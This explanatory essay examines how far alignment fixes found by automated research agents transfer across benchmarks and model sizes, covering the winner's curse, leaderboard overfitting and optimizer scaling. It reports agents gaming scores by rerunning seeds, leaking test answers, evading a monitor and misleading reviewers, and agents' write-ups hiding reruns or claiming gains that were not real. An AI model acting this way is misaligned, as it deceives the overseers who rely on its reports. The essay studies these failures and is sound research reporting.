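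The second, larger experiment covered jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, Phi-4-mini, and each team received scores from a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods, and the researchers trained and scored 453 of them. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, with the median agent's best method closing 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

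Almost none of this carried over. The researchers tested each team's winner on three scores that the team had not seen, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team, on a scale from 0 to 1. One score rose and two fell. According to a caption by Chen and colleagues, one of the three scores measures how often the model answers harmless questions. A fall in that score means the model has become less helpful, but doesn't measure its resistance to new jailbreaks. Because only one score measures helpfulness, at least one of the two that fell must have come from a jailbreak benchmark.

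In the main study, agents working on the same model with several jailbreak benchmarks found a method that carried over to both StrongREJECT and Olmo-3-7B. Benchmark variety therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the comparison covers only two failures and the prompt-injection result comes from a single team. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible because it is hard to predict which one would lead agents to a general method.

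This also helps explain the weak-to-strong result. Those agents searched on chat preferences with one pair of models and one score, so their search resembled the narrow runs more than the main study. Their best method still carried over to mathematics almost undiminished, as the prompt-injection method did to InjecAgent. A narrow search can produce a method that works elsewhere, but the score from that search is a poor guide to where it will work.

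### A higher rank bought little extra safety

A developer will usually want to try the top method on the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues tested whether that method was also the safest, using deception and prompt injection as test cases. They ranked every method that had passed the capability check and improved results on all the benchmarks in the search. From each ranking they took a method near the bottom, one at the tenth percentile, one near the middle and the winner, and ran 100 three-turn Petri audits on each.

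| Petri score (lower is safer) | Untrained model | Near the bottom | Tenth percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked method did much better than the bottom-ranked one and about as well as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. On deception, the winner scored slightly worse than the middle method, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the winner could be anywhere from about 0.7 points safer to 1.1 points less safe.

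The worst deception method slightly improved every deception benchmark in the search, but in the audit the model behaved significantly worse than it had with no training.

The gains may level off because the benchmarks stop measuring anything that matters in conversation once a method has satisfied them, or because the small models are already about as safe as 30 minutes of training can make them. The gains may also never level off, if safety improves in proportion to the logarithm of the score. Doubling the score from 10% to 20% would then add as much safety as doubling it from 40% to 80%, and a plot with linear axes would look flat near the top even though safety was still improving. The researchers leave the question open because four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish these possibilities. With only one method at each rank, a single unusual method could also have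 shaped the whole pattern.

Another of their experiments offers some support. They repeated the search for two failures, sycophancy and power seeking, but let the agents train a method only if a judge model rated the idea as surprising. On sycophancy, the winner of this search scored higher on the benchmarks than the original winner (34% against 23%), but it did worse in the Petri audit and barely improved on the untrained model. On power seeking, both winners closed 41% of the headroom, but the surprising one was far safer in the audit. Each comparison involves only one method of each kind, but among methods that already score well, the benchmark score appears to be a poor guide to which will behave best in conversation.

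If that is right, a developer who can run only a few production trials should probably test several different approaches from the upper half of the leaderboard rather than only the top few methods. The top few are likely to be variations on one idea, since 98% of the agents' proposals for sycophancy and 95% of those for power seeking used the same basic kind of training. Testing different approaches would give up little expected safety and reduce the chance that all of them fail for the same reason.

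### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In the study's experiment closest to production training, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, so the experiment was a small trial of the plan to have each generation of models align the next. The checkpoint had received some supervised training with alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's alignment training.

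The agent had to address all ten failures together, and it could change only the training data. Chen and colleagues scored each attempt with a Petri audit instead of the public benchmarks. They rejected any dataset that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

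The agent tried each dataset on the Opus checkpoint itself and kept what worked there, so this result doesn't show that a method can carry over from a small model to a production one. The researchers also tested directly on the target models in two week-long runs on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. This may be a good way for a developer to avoid transferring methods between models, if it has enough compute for dozens of attempts. But later training could still undo the gains. The Opus checkpoint had most of its alignment training ahead of it, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

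The 65% is also the score the agent was trying to raise. In the experiments on small models, the researchers chose methods using benchmarks and then checked them with Petri. Here the Petri audit was used for both steps, and the winner was the best of more than 50 attempts on it. The paper describes no such selection for the released model, so comparing 65% with 72% probably makes the agent look somewhat better than it is.

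The 72% is the relevant baseline for deciding whether to adopt the dataset, but the full production recipe has not been tested with the 2,400 examples added. If those examples fix the same faults that Anthropic's own training fixes, the result would stay at about 72%. If they closed 65% of the remaining headroom, it would rise to about 90%. The published figures are compatible with both outcomes.

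Anthropic describes the winning dataset as about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The dataset has a little over 2,000 examples, which implies that the production procedure uses more than 30 million. The comparison leaves out the 50 or so attempts it took to find the dataset, and production training has to cover far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues make a comparison that is easier to check, with published recipes for open models. Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, about 125 times as many examples as the dataset, and Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons, about 580 times as many.

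On the Opus checkpoint, a search restricted to data got most of the way to the released model's score, which is surprising given an earlier experiment on sycophancy in the small models. When the researchers let agents construct any data they liked but limited them to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed only 4.5% of the headroom. Agents that could also change the training objective closed 26.4%, which suggested that the objective mattered far more than the data. The percentages are not directly comparable with the Opus result, because the two experiments used different tests and covered different failures, and the small-model result comes from one run under each condition. Still, a developer who relied on the small-model result might never have tried the approach that worked on the large model.

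### From "reliably" to "well-characterized"

Chen and colleagues first published the study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version, which has the same main experiments and results, is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title is narrower and more accurate, because the agents had a benchmark or an audit for every failure they worked on. They would have had nothing to improve against on a failure that nobody had yet learned to measure.

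Some other wording also became more careful. In the blog post, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later version of Chen and colleagues' paper, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" decide, with no claim that they are objective. People chose those benchmarks, and AI judges score several of them. The first version of the abstract describes the agents as "preserving general capability", and the later one adds "largely". This is more accurate because the reported methods lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures.

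The two versions also list different jailbreak benchmarks. The blog post includes attacks that assign the model a persona, while the later paper lists attacks that append machine-generated text to the request. Because the choice of benchmark affected the single-benchmark searches so much, anyone repeating the jailbreak experiment would first need to know which set the agents used.

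## How much of a reported gain does the search itself create?

Part of any winning score is luck, because the search picks its winner by score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reported figures, each the best of roughly 150 scored methods, are "biased upwards" for this reason. That luck is specific to one set of measurements, so it does not carry over when a developer applies the method elsewhere. A method can therefore seem to lose a benefit in production that it never had.

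### The winner's curse

Suppose an agent tries 150 training methods that have no effect and scores each on 200 questions, about the average size of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used. If the model gets 70% of such questions right, each score has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. The methods will score about 70% on average, but the agent reports the best one, and the largest of 150 independent, normally distributed errors averages about 2.6 standard errors. The best method will therefore seem to gain more than eight points on average, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

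The effect grows slowly with the number of trials. The largest of 10 errors averages about 1.5 standard errors, and the largest of 1,000 averages about 3.2. For n independent trials, the average is at most √(2 ln n) standard errors.

The figure is smaller for an agent's trials because their errors are correlated. Every method faces the same questions, so an easy set raises all the scores together without putting any method ahead. Many of the methods are also variations on one idea and tend to get the same questions right. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of ρ, the winner's average luck falls to 2.6 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors. With a correlation of 0.75 that is 1.3, and the best useless method seems to gain about four points instead of eight.

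The scoring rule also affects how much luck can add to a reported gain. Under the geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used, a method with no effect has about one chance in eight of scoring above zero on three benchmarks, since all three have to improve. But the same rule magnifies luck on whichever benchmark improves least. The best sycophancy method's overall score of 26% implies that it closed about 8% of the headroom on its weakest benchmark. If it had closed 4% there, the overall score would have been 21%. On a benchmark with 40 points of headroom and 200 questions, the difference between closing 4% and 8% is about three answers.

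### How far to discount a winning score

Real methods differ in quality, so a high score is evidence of a good method as well as of luck. Suppose that the true gains of the methods in a search follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that measurement adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. If a method's measured gain is x, then

expected true gain = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (x − μ)

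The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between methods. If true gains average 10 points with a standard deviation of 5, and measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 5, the fraction is 25/50, or one half. A method measured at 28 is 18 points above the mean, so its expected true gain is 10 + 9, or 19 points. The other 9 points are luck. A score of 28 is normal for the best of 150 methods in this example, because measured gains would have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points and the highest of 150 would average between 28 and 29.

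If a developer then applied this method in production and gained 19 points, the method would have transferred completely, even though the gain was a third smaller than reported. Repeating the original test once would be too noisy to confirm this. With the same amount of noise, the result would fall between about 7 and 31 points 95% of the time. A larger test at the start would have helped more. If the noise comes entirely from the choice of questions, using four times as many would halve it, and a measured gain of 28 points would then imply a true gain of about 24.

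The formula is hard to use because the right mean depends on which methods belong in the comparison. In Chen and colleagues' searches, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. Later methods therefore came from a better group than early ones, and shrinking the winner's score towards the average of all 150 would discount it too much. But the last few improvements in a search are often about as small as the noise, so they are the most likely to be luck.

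Selection also affects the safeguards around a search. In a week-long run on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, Chen and colleagues rejected any submission that clearly made the model refuse harmless requests more often. A judge rated this from 1 to 10, and a submission failed if its whole confidence interval lay above 1.005. The winner barely passed, with an interval that began at 1.004. Twelve submissions had outscored it, but all failed this check. When a search produces many candidates close to a limit, it will tend to pick one whose side effects the check happened to underestimate.

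### How a test set becomes a training signal

An agent can overfit a benchmark without ever seeing the test questions, because the scores carry information about them. Chen and colleagues' claim that such an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" is therefore too strong. An agent that keeps a change when the score rises and drops it when the score falls uses the test set much as training uses data, but with slower and coarser feedback. After enough rounds, its method may suit those 200 questions better than it suits others of the same kind. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis because each step depends on what earlier steps revealed about the same data.

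Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a competitor can overfit to a leaderboard using only the scores it returns. They simulated a machine learning competition with 12,000 yes-or-no answers, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. They submitted random guesses and combined those that scored at least 50%. The combined entry scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers.

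This kind of feedback can provably inflate a score by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. If the participant fixes all the submissions in advance, the inflation grows only with √(log k / n), as in the winner's curse. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first inflation by ten and the second by about 1.4.

Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so participants learn very little from small fluctuations. Whatever strategy a participant follows, the error in the best published score is, with high probability, at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. The number of submissions hardly affects this bound, but because of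 the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many questions. Parallel agents could need more still, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine agents with separate accounts would need nine times as many, but sharing one account should avoid this.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a different way to protect the test set. The analyst has full access to the training data but can query the held-out data only through a program. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, the program compares the averages on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise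 added. It stops answering after it has done this a fixed number of times. An estimate from any other source can replace the training figure, so an agent could supply a score from its own practice questions.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget B runs out (τ here is an allowed error, not a spread). For m queries, and leaving out constants and a smaller logarithmic term, this needs roughly

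n = √B × ln(m/β) / τ²

held-out examples. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the analyst can ask an enormous number of questions, provided that few of them involve overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this as the method's weakness: it can handle only quadratically many "bad" hypotheses in the size of the held-out set. An agent hunting for a high score would use up its budget much faster than an analyst whose ideas mostly hold up.

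Both guarantees are narrower than a developer needs. They ensure only that a trained model's score is close to what the same model would get on new questions from the same source. They don't cover a different benchmark, a larger model, or even the same method with a different random seed. A lucky seed can produce a model that really is better, and that advantage disappears only when someone trains another model with a different seed.

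These theorems also describe the worst case. People usually overfit much less, though AI agents have been less restrained. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real Kaggle competition with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. They suggest that many participants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one, which amounts to following the Ladder voluntarily. Researchers who later retested image classifiers on new photographs also found little overfitting.

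### What agents did with noisy scores

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that letting agents score their work without limit turned the test set into a validation set, used to choose between methods instead of to judge the final one. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also exploited the scoring service to learn some of the test answers. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched one weakness, the agents found others.

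Wen and colleagues report that limiting the number of submissions suppressed these tricks only when the cap was as low as about 10 over hundreds of hours of searching. Under any practical cap, the agents submitted more carefully but still used the same tricks.

Chen and colleagues had stricter rules and a monitor that read each agent's full record afterwards, including its reasoning. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer of proposals. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three of its leaderboard,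 and none was among the methods that the researchers reported.

This is reassuring about cheating but provides little evidence about how much of the gain is luck. An agent that makes a trivial change and resubmits breaks no rule, but it gets another chance to score well by luck. The researchers also point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Arcadia Impact's alignment team, which ran several automated research projects in 2026, found the same behaviour in runs with four to six Claude agents and a shared leaderboard. In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could complete a bundle from some of its items. The score rose steadily, and the human researcher thought the run had gone well. The team then copied agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what they were working on.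 One agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public test as uninformative and was optimising directly against the held-out score. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row to exploit that noise.

The essay-writing run went worse. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and were resubmitting the same text until it got a high one. When the researchers told them to do better science, they kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. A second run, with a different Claude model and no intervention, had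 a similar result. One agent started collecting real data after a restart cleared its memory, but it went back to maximising its score as soon as it lost first place.

In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, agents studying how to make a hidden behaviour survive further training reached the maximum score almost at once. The score could no longer measure improvement, so they devised harder tests of their own and used those to improve their methods. They did so again when the researchers repeated the run. These are only a few projects, and, as the team says, an agent's account of its own motives may be false. The resubmissions are firmer evidence because the record of them doesn't depend on what the agents say.

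Cheating can also distort an outside evaluator's results. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

### What agents wrote about their results

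Correcting for the winner's curse requires knowing how many trials were run, which an agent's own write-up may omit. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. Both models struggled, then re-ran nearly identical training so that chance would make their methods look better. Their transcripts show that they knew this would falsely inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the re-runs only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them.

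Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported that it did. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye counted just the legitimate part and allowed for its slower training. Both write-ups also overstated how original the techniques were.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, saw similar overstatement in four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish, three of which failed. The agents reported success despite obvious problems, and in one case kept testing a hypothesis when their baseline performed 95% below its published level. Trehan and Chopra traced some of this to agents that judged an experiment by reading another agent's summary instead of the raw logs. Four attempts with 2025 models can't show how common the problem is now,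 but Epoch AI's results suggest that newer models still have it.

Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up each method before seeing any results, and the leaderboard recorded every score, so an agent could not invent a better explanation afterwards or hide its failed attempts. These safeguards do not remove the effect of luck on the winning score.

### What a held-out test can reveal

Luck, fitting to a benchmark and cheating can all produce a score that falls on a new test. Unlike luck, fitting produces a real and repeatable improvement, but the improvement is in whatever the benchmark rewards. In a run on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 on the combined safety score, against 21.6 for the best one that Chen and colleagues accepted. The higher-scoring submission had made the model refuse more harmless requests. Another training run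 would probably have produced the same result, since refusing more often reliably makes a model look safe.

The usual answer to all these worries is a held-out test. How much it helps depends on the kind of test and what inflated the score.

| Check | Luck | Fitting to the benchmark | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trained model, new questions from the same benchmark | Removes luck with the questions but not with the seed | Misses it, except for fitting to particular questions | Reveals the use of leaked answers |
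| Method retrained with new seeds, new questions from the same benchmark | Removes both kinds | Misses it, with the same exception | Also exposes picked seeds |
| Method retrained with new seeds, a different benchmark | Removes both kinds | Reveals it if the benchmarks reward different things | Reveals tricks that work on only one benchmark |
| Review of the code and logs | Shows how many trials there were | May show what the method exploits | Reveals what the reviewer recognises |

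A held-out test works best against luck. Its errors are independent of the search, so the winner's score on it is accurate on average, provided that researchers use the test only once and report that score instead of the one from the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose among the top three methods on each leaderboard. The largest of three independent errors averages 0.85 standard errors, or nearly three points on 200 questions, which is still far less than the luck from picking the best of 150.

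Held-out tests are less reliable for detecting fitting, because a new benchmark can reward the same thing as the old one. Wen and colleagues had a separate set of harder math and code questions, and methods that exploited patterns in how the researchers had built the datasets did well on those too. Held-out tests would also miss an agent's cheating if the trick worked on any test the same team would build, so someone would have to read the code to notice it.

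A series of tests can partly separate the causes. Say a method gains 28 points in the search, 19 after retraining with new seeds and new questions, and 8 on a different benchmark for the same failure. Roughly nine points of the original gain were luck or leaked answers. The further 11-point drop could come from fitting to the first benchmark, from a trick that works only on that benchmark, or from the second benchmark being harder to improve on, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

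Luck probably explains little of the result on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' best weak-to-strong method worked almost as well on mathematics as on chat data, so most of its score was not noise. EM posterior labelling, the method the team took to production, is harder to judge because its PGR of 0.78 comes from a search with unlimited scoring. A rerun with new seeds and new chat data would show how much gain there was to transfer, but Wen and colleagues report none.

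## Does a gain found on a small model survive on a large one?

A real gain on a small model can be much smaller, or absent, on a model a hundred times the size. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, because researchers there have tried the same method at many sizes. Tests of alignment methods found by agents usually involve two sizes, with the larger model at most 4.7 times the size of the smaller. A production model of 375 billion parameters is about 94 times the size of a 4-billion-parameter proxy model, so those tests cover at most about a third of the distance on a logarithmic scale.

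### Three ways a benefit can change

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. As training compute C grows, loss tends to fall along a power law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that no amount of compute can get below, A sets how far above E the curve starts, and α sets how fast it falls. For example, a baseline might have E = 2, A = 1 and α = 0.10, with compute measured in multiples of the small experiment's, so that C = 1 there. Three new methods all have A = 0.967. In the small experiment, each lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.967. The baseline would need 1.4 times as much compute to match that, and this ratio is called the speed-up.

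The methods differ only in α, and setting the losses equal gives

speed-up = 1.4 × C^((α − 0.10) / 0.10)

The table shows each method's speed-up, with the reduction in loss in brackets.

| Method | Small experiment | 1,000 times the compute | 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (α = 0.100) | 1.4 (0.033) | 1.4 (0.017) | 1.4 (0.008) |
| Growing (α = 0.105) | 1.4 (0.033) | 2.0 (0.033) | 2.8 (0.025) |
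| Decaying (α = 0.095) | 1.4 (0.033) | 1.0 (0.000) | 0.7 (−0.009) |

The method whose advantage decays with scale falls behind the baseline beyond about 840 times the original compute. A difference of 0.005 in the exponent is enough to cause this, and experiments at a single size cannot detect that difference.

Even the method with a constant compute saving seems to help less at larger scales when measured by loss, because the same saving reduces the loss by less as the curve flattens. Alignment scores need not follow power laws, so for them these curves are only a guide to what can happen.

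### A speed-up that shrank

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual choice for language models is AdamW, which scales the change to each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon treat each matrix of parameters as a whole. Several groups have claimed that their new optimizers train models twice as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, checked such claims by comparing eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. (This study was led by Kaiyue Wen, not the Jiaxin Wen who led the study that included the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.) They trained each model on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before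 training, by changing one at a time until nothing improved. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's losses to estimate how much data AdamW would have needed to match each of the other optimizers.

Much of the claimed advantage over AdamW came from badly tuned baselines. On a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate (the size of each training step) in a popular AdamW recipe made training about twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best speed-ups were at most 1.4 times on the smallest model, around 1.3 on the middle sizes and 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that largest size, Muon no longer helped on ordinary benchmarks, averaging 66.98% against AdamW's 67.15%.

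Between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up fell by 0.3, or about 0.28 for every tenfold increase in size. If it kept falling at that rate, the remaining gain of 0.1 would disappear at just under 3 billion parameters.

This extrapolation illustrates how quickly a benefit could run out, but it is a poor forecast. A line fits any two points perfectly, and the result depends heavily on rounding. If the speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters were really 1.15, the line would reach zero benefit near 5 billion parameters. If it were 1.05, the line would reach zero near 1.7 billion. Nothing in the theory requires a straight line, and the benefit could level off at 1.1. Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted a fuller scaling law to 16 runs, and it predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But they also note that Moonshot's Kimi K2, a very large production model,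 used a variant of Muon.

### Did the method fade, or were the settings wrong?

The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. Tuning a large model is expensive, so researchers usually tune a small one and scale the settings up by some rule. If the rule suits the old method better than the new one, the new method will seem to lose its benefit as the model grows.

Very small errors in loss can greatly change an optimizer's apparent speed-up. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the relative change in compute is about 1/α times the relative change in loss. If α is 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. By the same arithmetic, an optimizer with a true speed-up of 1.4 would appear to have a speed-up of 1.1 if poor settings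 raised its loss by 1.2%.

Qiu and colleagues tested the objection. They tuned three matrix-based optimizers, including Muon, on a model of 190 million parameters, then trained models of up to 1.4 billion, using the same model shapes as Wen, Hall and colleagues. When they kept the settings constant as the models grew, the speed-up over AdamW quickly vanished. The speed-up stayed near 1.4 at every size when they instead adjusted the learning rate by a rule derived for each optimizer and reduced weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) in proportion to the model's width. When they gave Muon a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

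Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted a formula for how each important setting should change with model size. For Muon, they had identified only the learning rate as needing to change, while for AdamW they also adjusted weight decay, batch size and the warm-up period. Qiu and colleagues found that scaling weight decay mattered about as much for performance as scaling the learning rate. Wen, Hall and colleagues also checked their formula against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. These differences in tuning may well explain part of the decline they measured.

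Kaiyue Wen's later work supports this. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaces weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that holds the size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was still only about 10% faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training. Across models of different widths and depths, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with two to four with weight decay. In a run at 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both by hand.

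Some of that improvement comes from Hyperball, not Muon. On a public training benchmark, AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach the target loss, while Adam with Hyperball reached a slightly lower loss in 4,875. The fairest test of whether Muon's own advantage survives on larger models would use Hyperball with both Muon and Adam at every model size.

A third group also found a constant multiplier. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), the fitted exponents for three optimizers were nearly identical, at about 0.05, and AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss. So wrong settings probably account for much of the apparent decay in gains up to about a billion parameters. Larger comparisons are rarer, and most researchers can't afford the careful tuning needed to check them.

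Whether Muon's advantage survives also depends on whether a developer is short of data or training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps on image-generating models of four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step takes longer, and AdamW reached the same losses in less time over the range of training that the researchers highlight. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on two small language models, where Muon won every comparison with equal data but AdamW led when the researchers measured training time.

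The same problem can affect an alignment method. If a developer applies it to a production model with the agent's original settings, a poor result could be due to either the method or the settings. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 covered several configurations, so wrong settings are a less likely explanation for its result, though still a possible one.

### Curves that crossed after fine-tuning

Better settings don't always prevent a reversal. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*) pretrained nearly 600 models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon or AdamW, then ran about 29,000 fine-tuning experiments on them. Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every data budget. To compare the models after fine-tuning, they measured how well each learned the new task and how much of its pretraining it forgot.

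With little pretraining data, the Muon models did better than the AdamW models on both. With more data, the AdamW models overtook them, and did so sooner at larger model sizes. On a dataset of mathematical questions, this happened at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter models but at only 10 for the 600-million-parameter ones. For comparison, Instella-MoE was trained on over 400 tokens per parameter. The reversal also appeared when the researchers chose the pretraining settings for the best result after fine-tuning, so tuning for the wrong goal doesn't fully explain it.

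The reversal in fine-tuning may occur partly because Muon and AdamW produce models that tolerate different amounts of disturbance. For each prediction, tolerance was measured as the gap between the model's score for the correct token and its average score for the wrong ones, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. A model with a higher ratio can absorb more disturbance before it starts getting the token wrong. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio at small data budgets, and models trained with AdamW had it at large ones, which matches the reversal. A similar shift has been proved to happen after one training step in a much simpler model of memory.

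This pattern is worrying for alignment because developers do most alignment training after pretraining. One method could beat another in a short experiment on a lightly trained small model but lose to it on the heavily trained production model, and the measure used during pretraining would not predict the reversal.

### Gains that grow

Some methods help large models far more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied why training language models took so much less compute in 2023 than in 2012. An earlier estimate put the total gain at a factor of 22,000, but when they removed individual innovations from a small model, they could account for less than a factor of ten.

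They then trained models of different sizes to see how the gains changed with compute. Most gains were roughly the same multiplier at every scale. Removing newer activation functions, normalisation methods, position encodings and learning-rate schedules all at once barely changed the exponent relating loss to compute. The largest exception was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time, with Transformers. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data also became more valuable at scale.

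The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest Transformer in the study had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 350 depends on extrapolating a fitted curve across several orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers also found little published guidance on training large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap, an objection that also applied to Muon.

If the pattern holds more widely, small adjustments to an existing recipe will tend to give the same proportional gain on larger models, while the gains from changing what a model can learn from more data may grow. Alignment methods might not fit clearly into either group, since scale can both help and hurt a method like the agents' fix for deception.

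### Can a small model at least pick the winner?

A developer choosing between two methods needs to know which will be better at full scale, but not by how much. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small experiments predict this correctly for pretraining data. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, with three random seeds. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

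Rankings from 150-million-parameter models were right for about 80% of pairs of collections, where guessing would get 50%. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 came out in the wrong order. None of the eight methods that extrapolated a curve fitted to several small model sizes gave better decisions for the same compute.

How well a small model predicted the winner at the target size varied a lot by test. Some easy science questions gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, but a set of yes-or-no questions gave almost no useful information until the models were nearly at the target size. Measuring the probability the small model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting right and wrong answers, helped because it picks up progress a model may be making on questions it still gets wrong.

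An 80% success rate is useful for discarding bad options. It is less useful at the end of an agent's search, when the top few methods have similar scores, because small-model rankings are presumably least reliable for nearly equal options. However, choosing the slightly worse of two close options does little harm.

Poorly chosen training settings can also distort rankings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained the same 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version looked better. Developers tune the settings to suit whichever dataset they adopt, so a comparison at one fixed setting doesn't measure which dataset would perform better after tuning.

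Their solution was to train the small models with a learning rate at least thirty times lower than usual. After one training step with learning rate η, the change in loss is roughly

change = −η × (how well the data matches the goal) + η² × (a term for the curvature of the loss)

At a very low learning rate the second term almost disappears, leaving a comparison of the data itself. Across 23 datasets, training small models at such a rate raised the correlation between their ranking of the datasets and that of tuned 1-billion-parameter models above 0.95, even though the small models themselves were bad. The same approach may not work for alignment methods, many of which change the training objective as well as the data.

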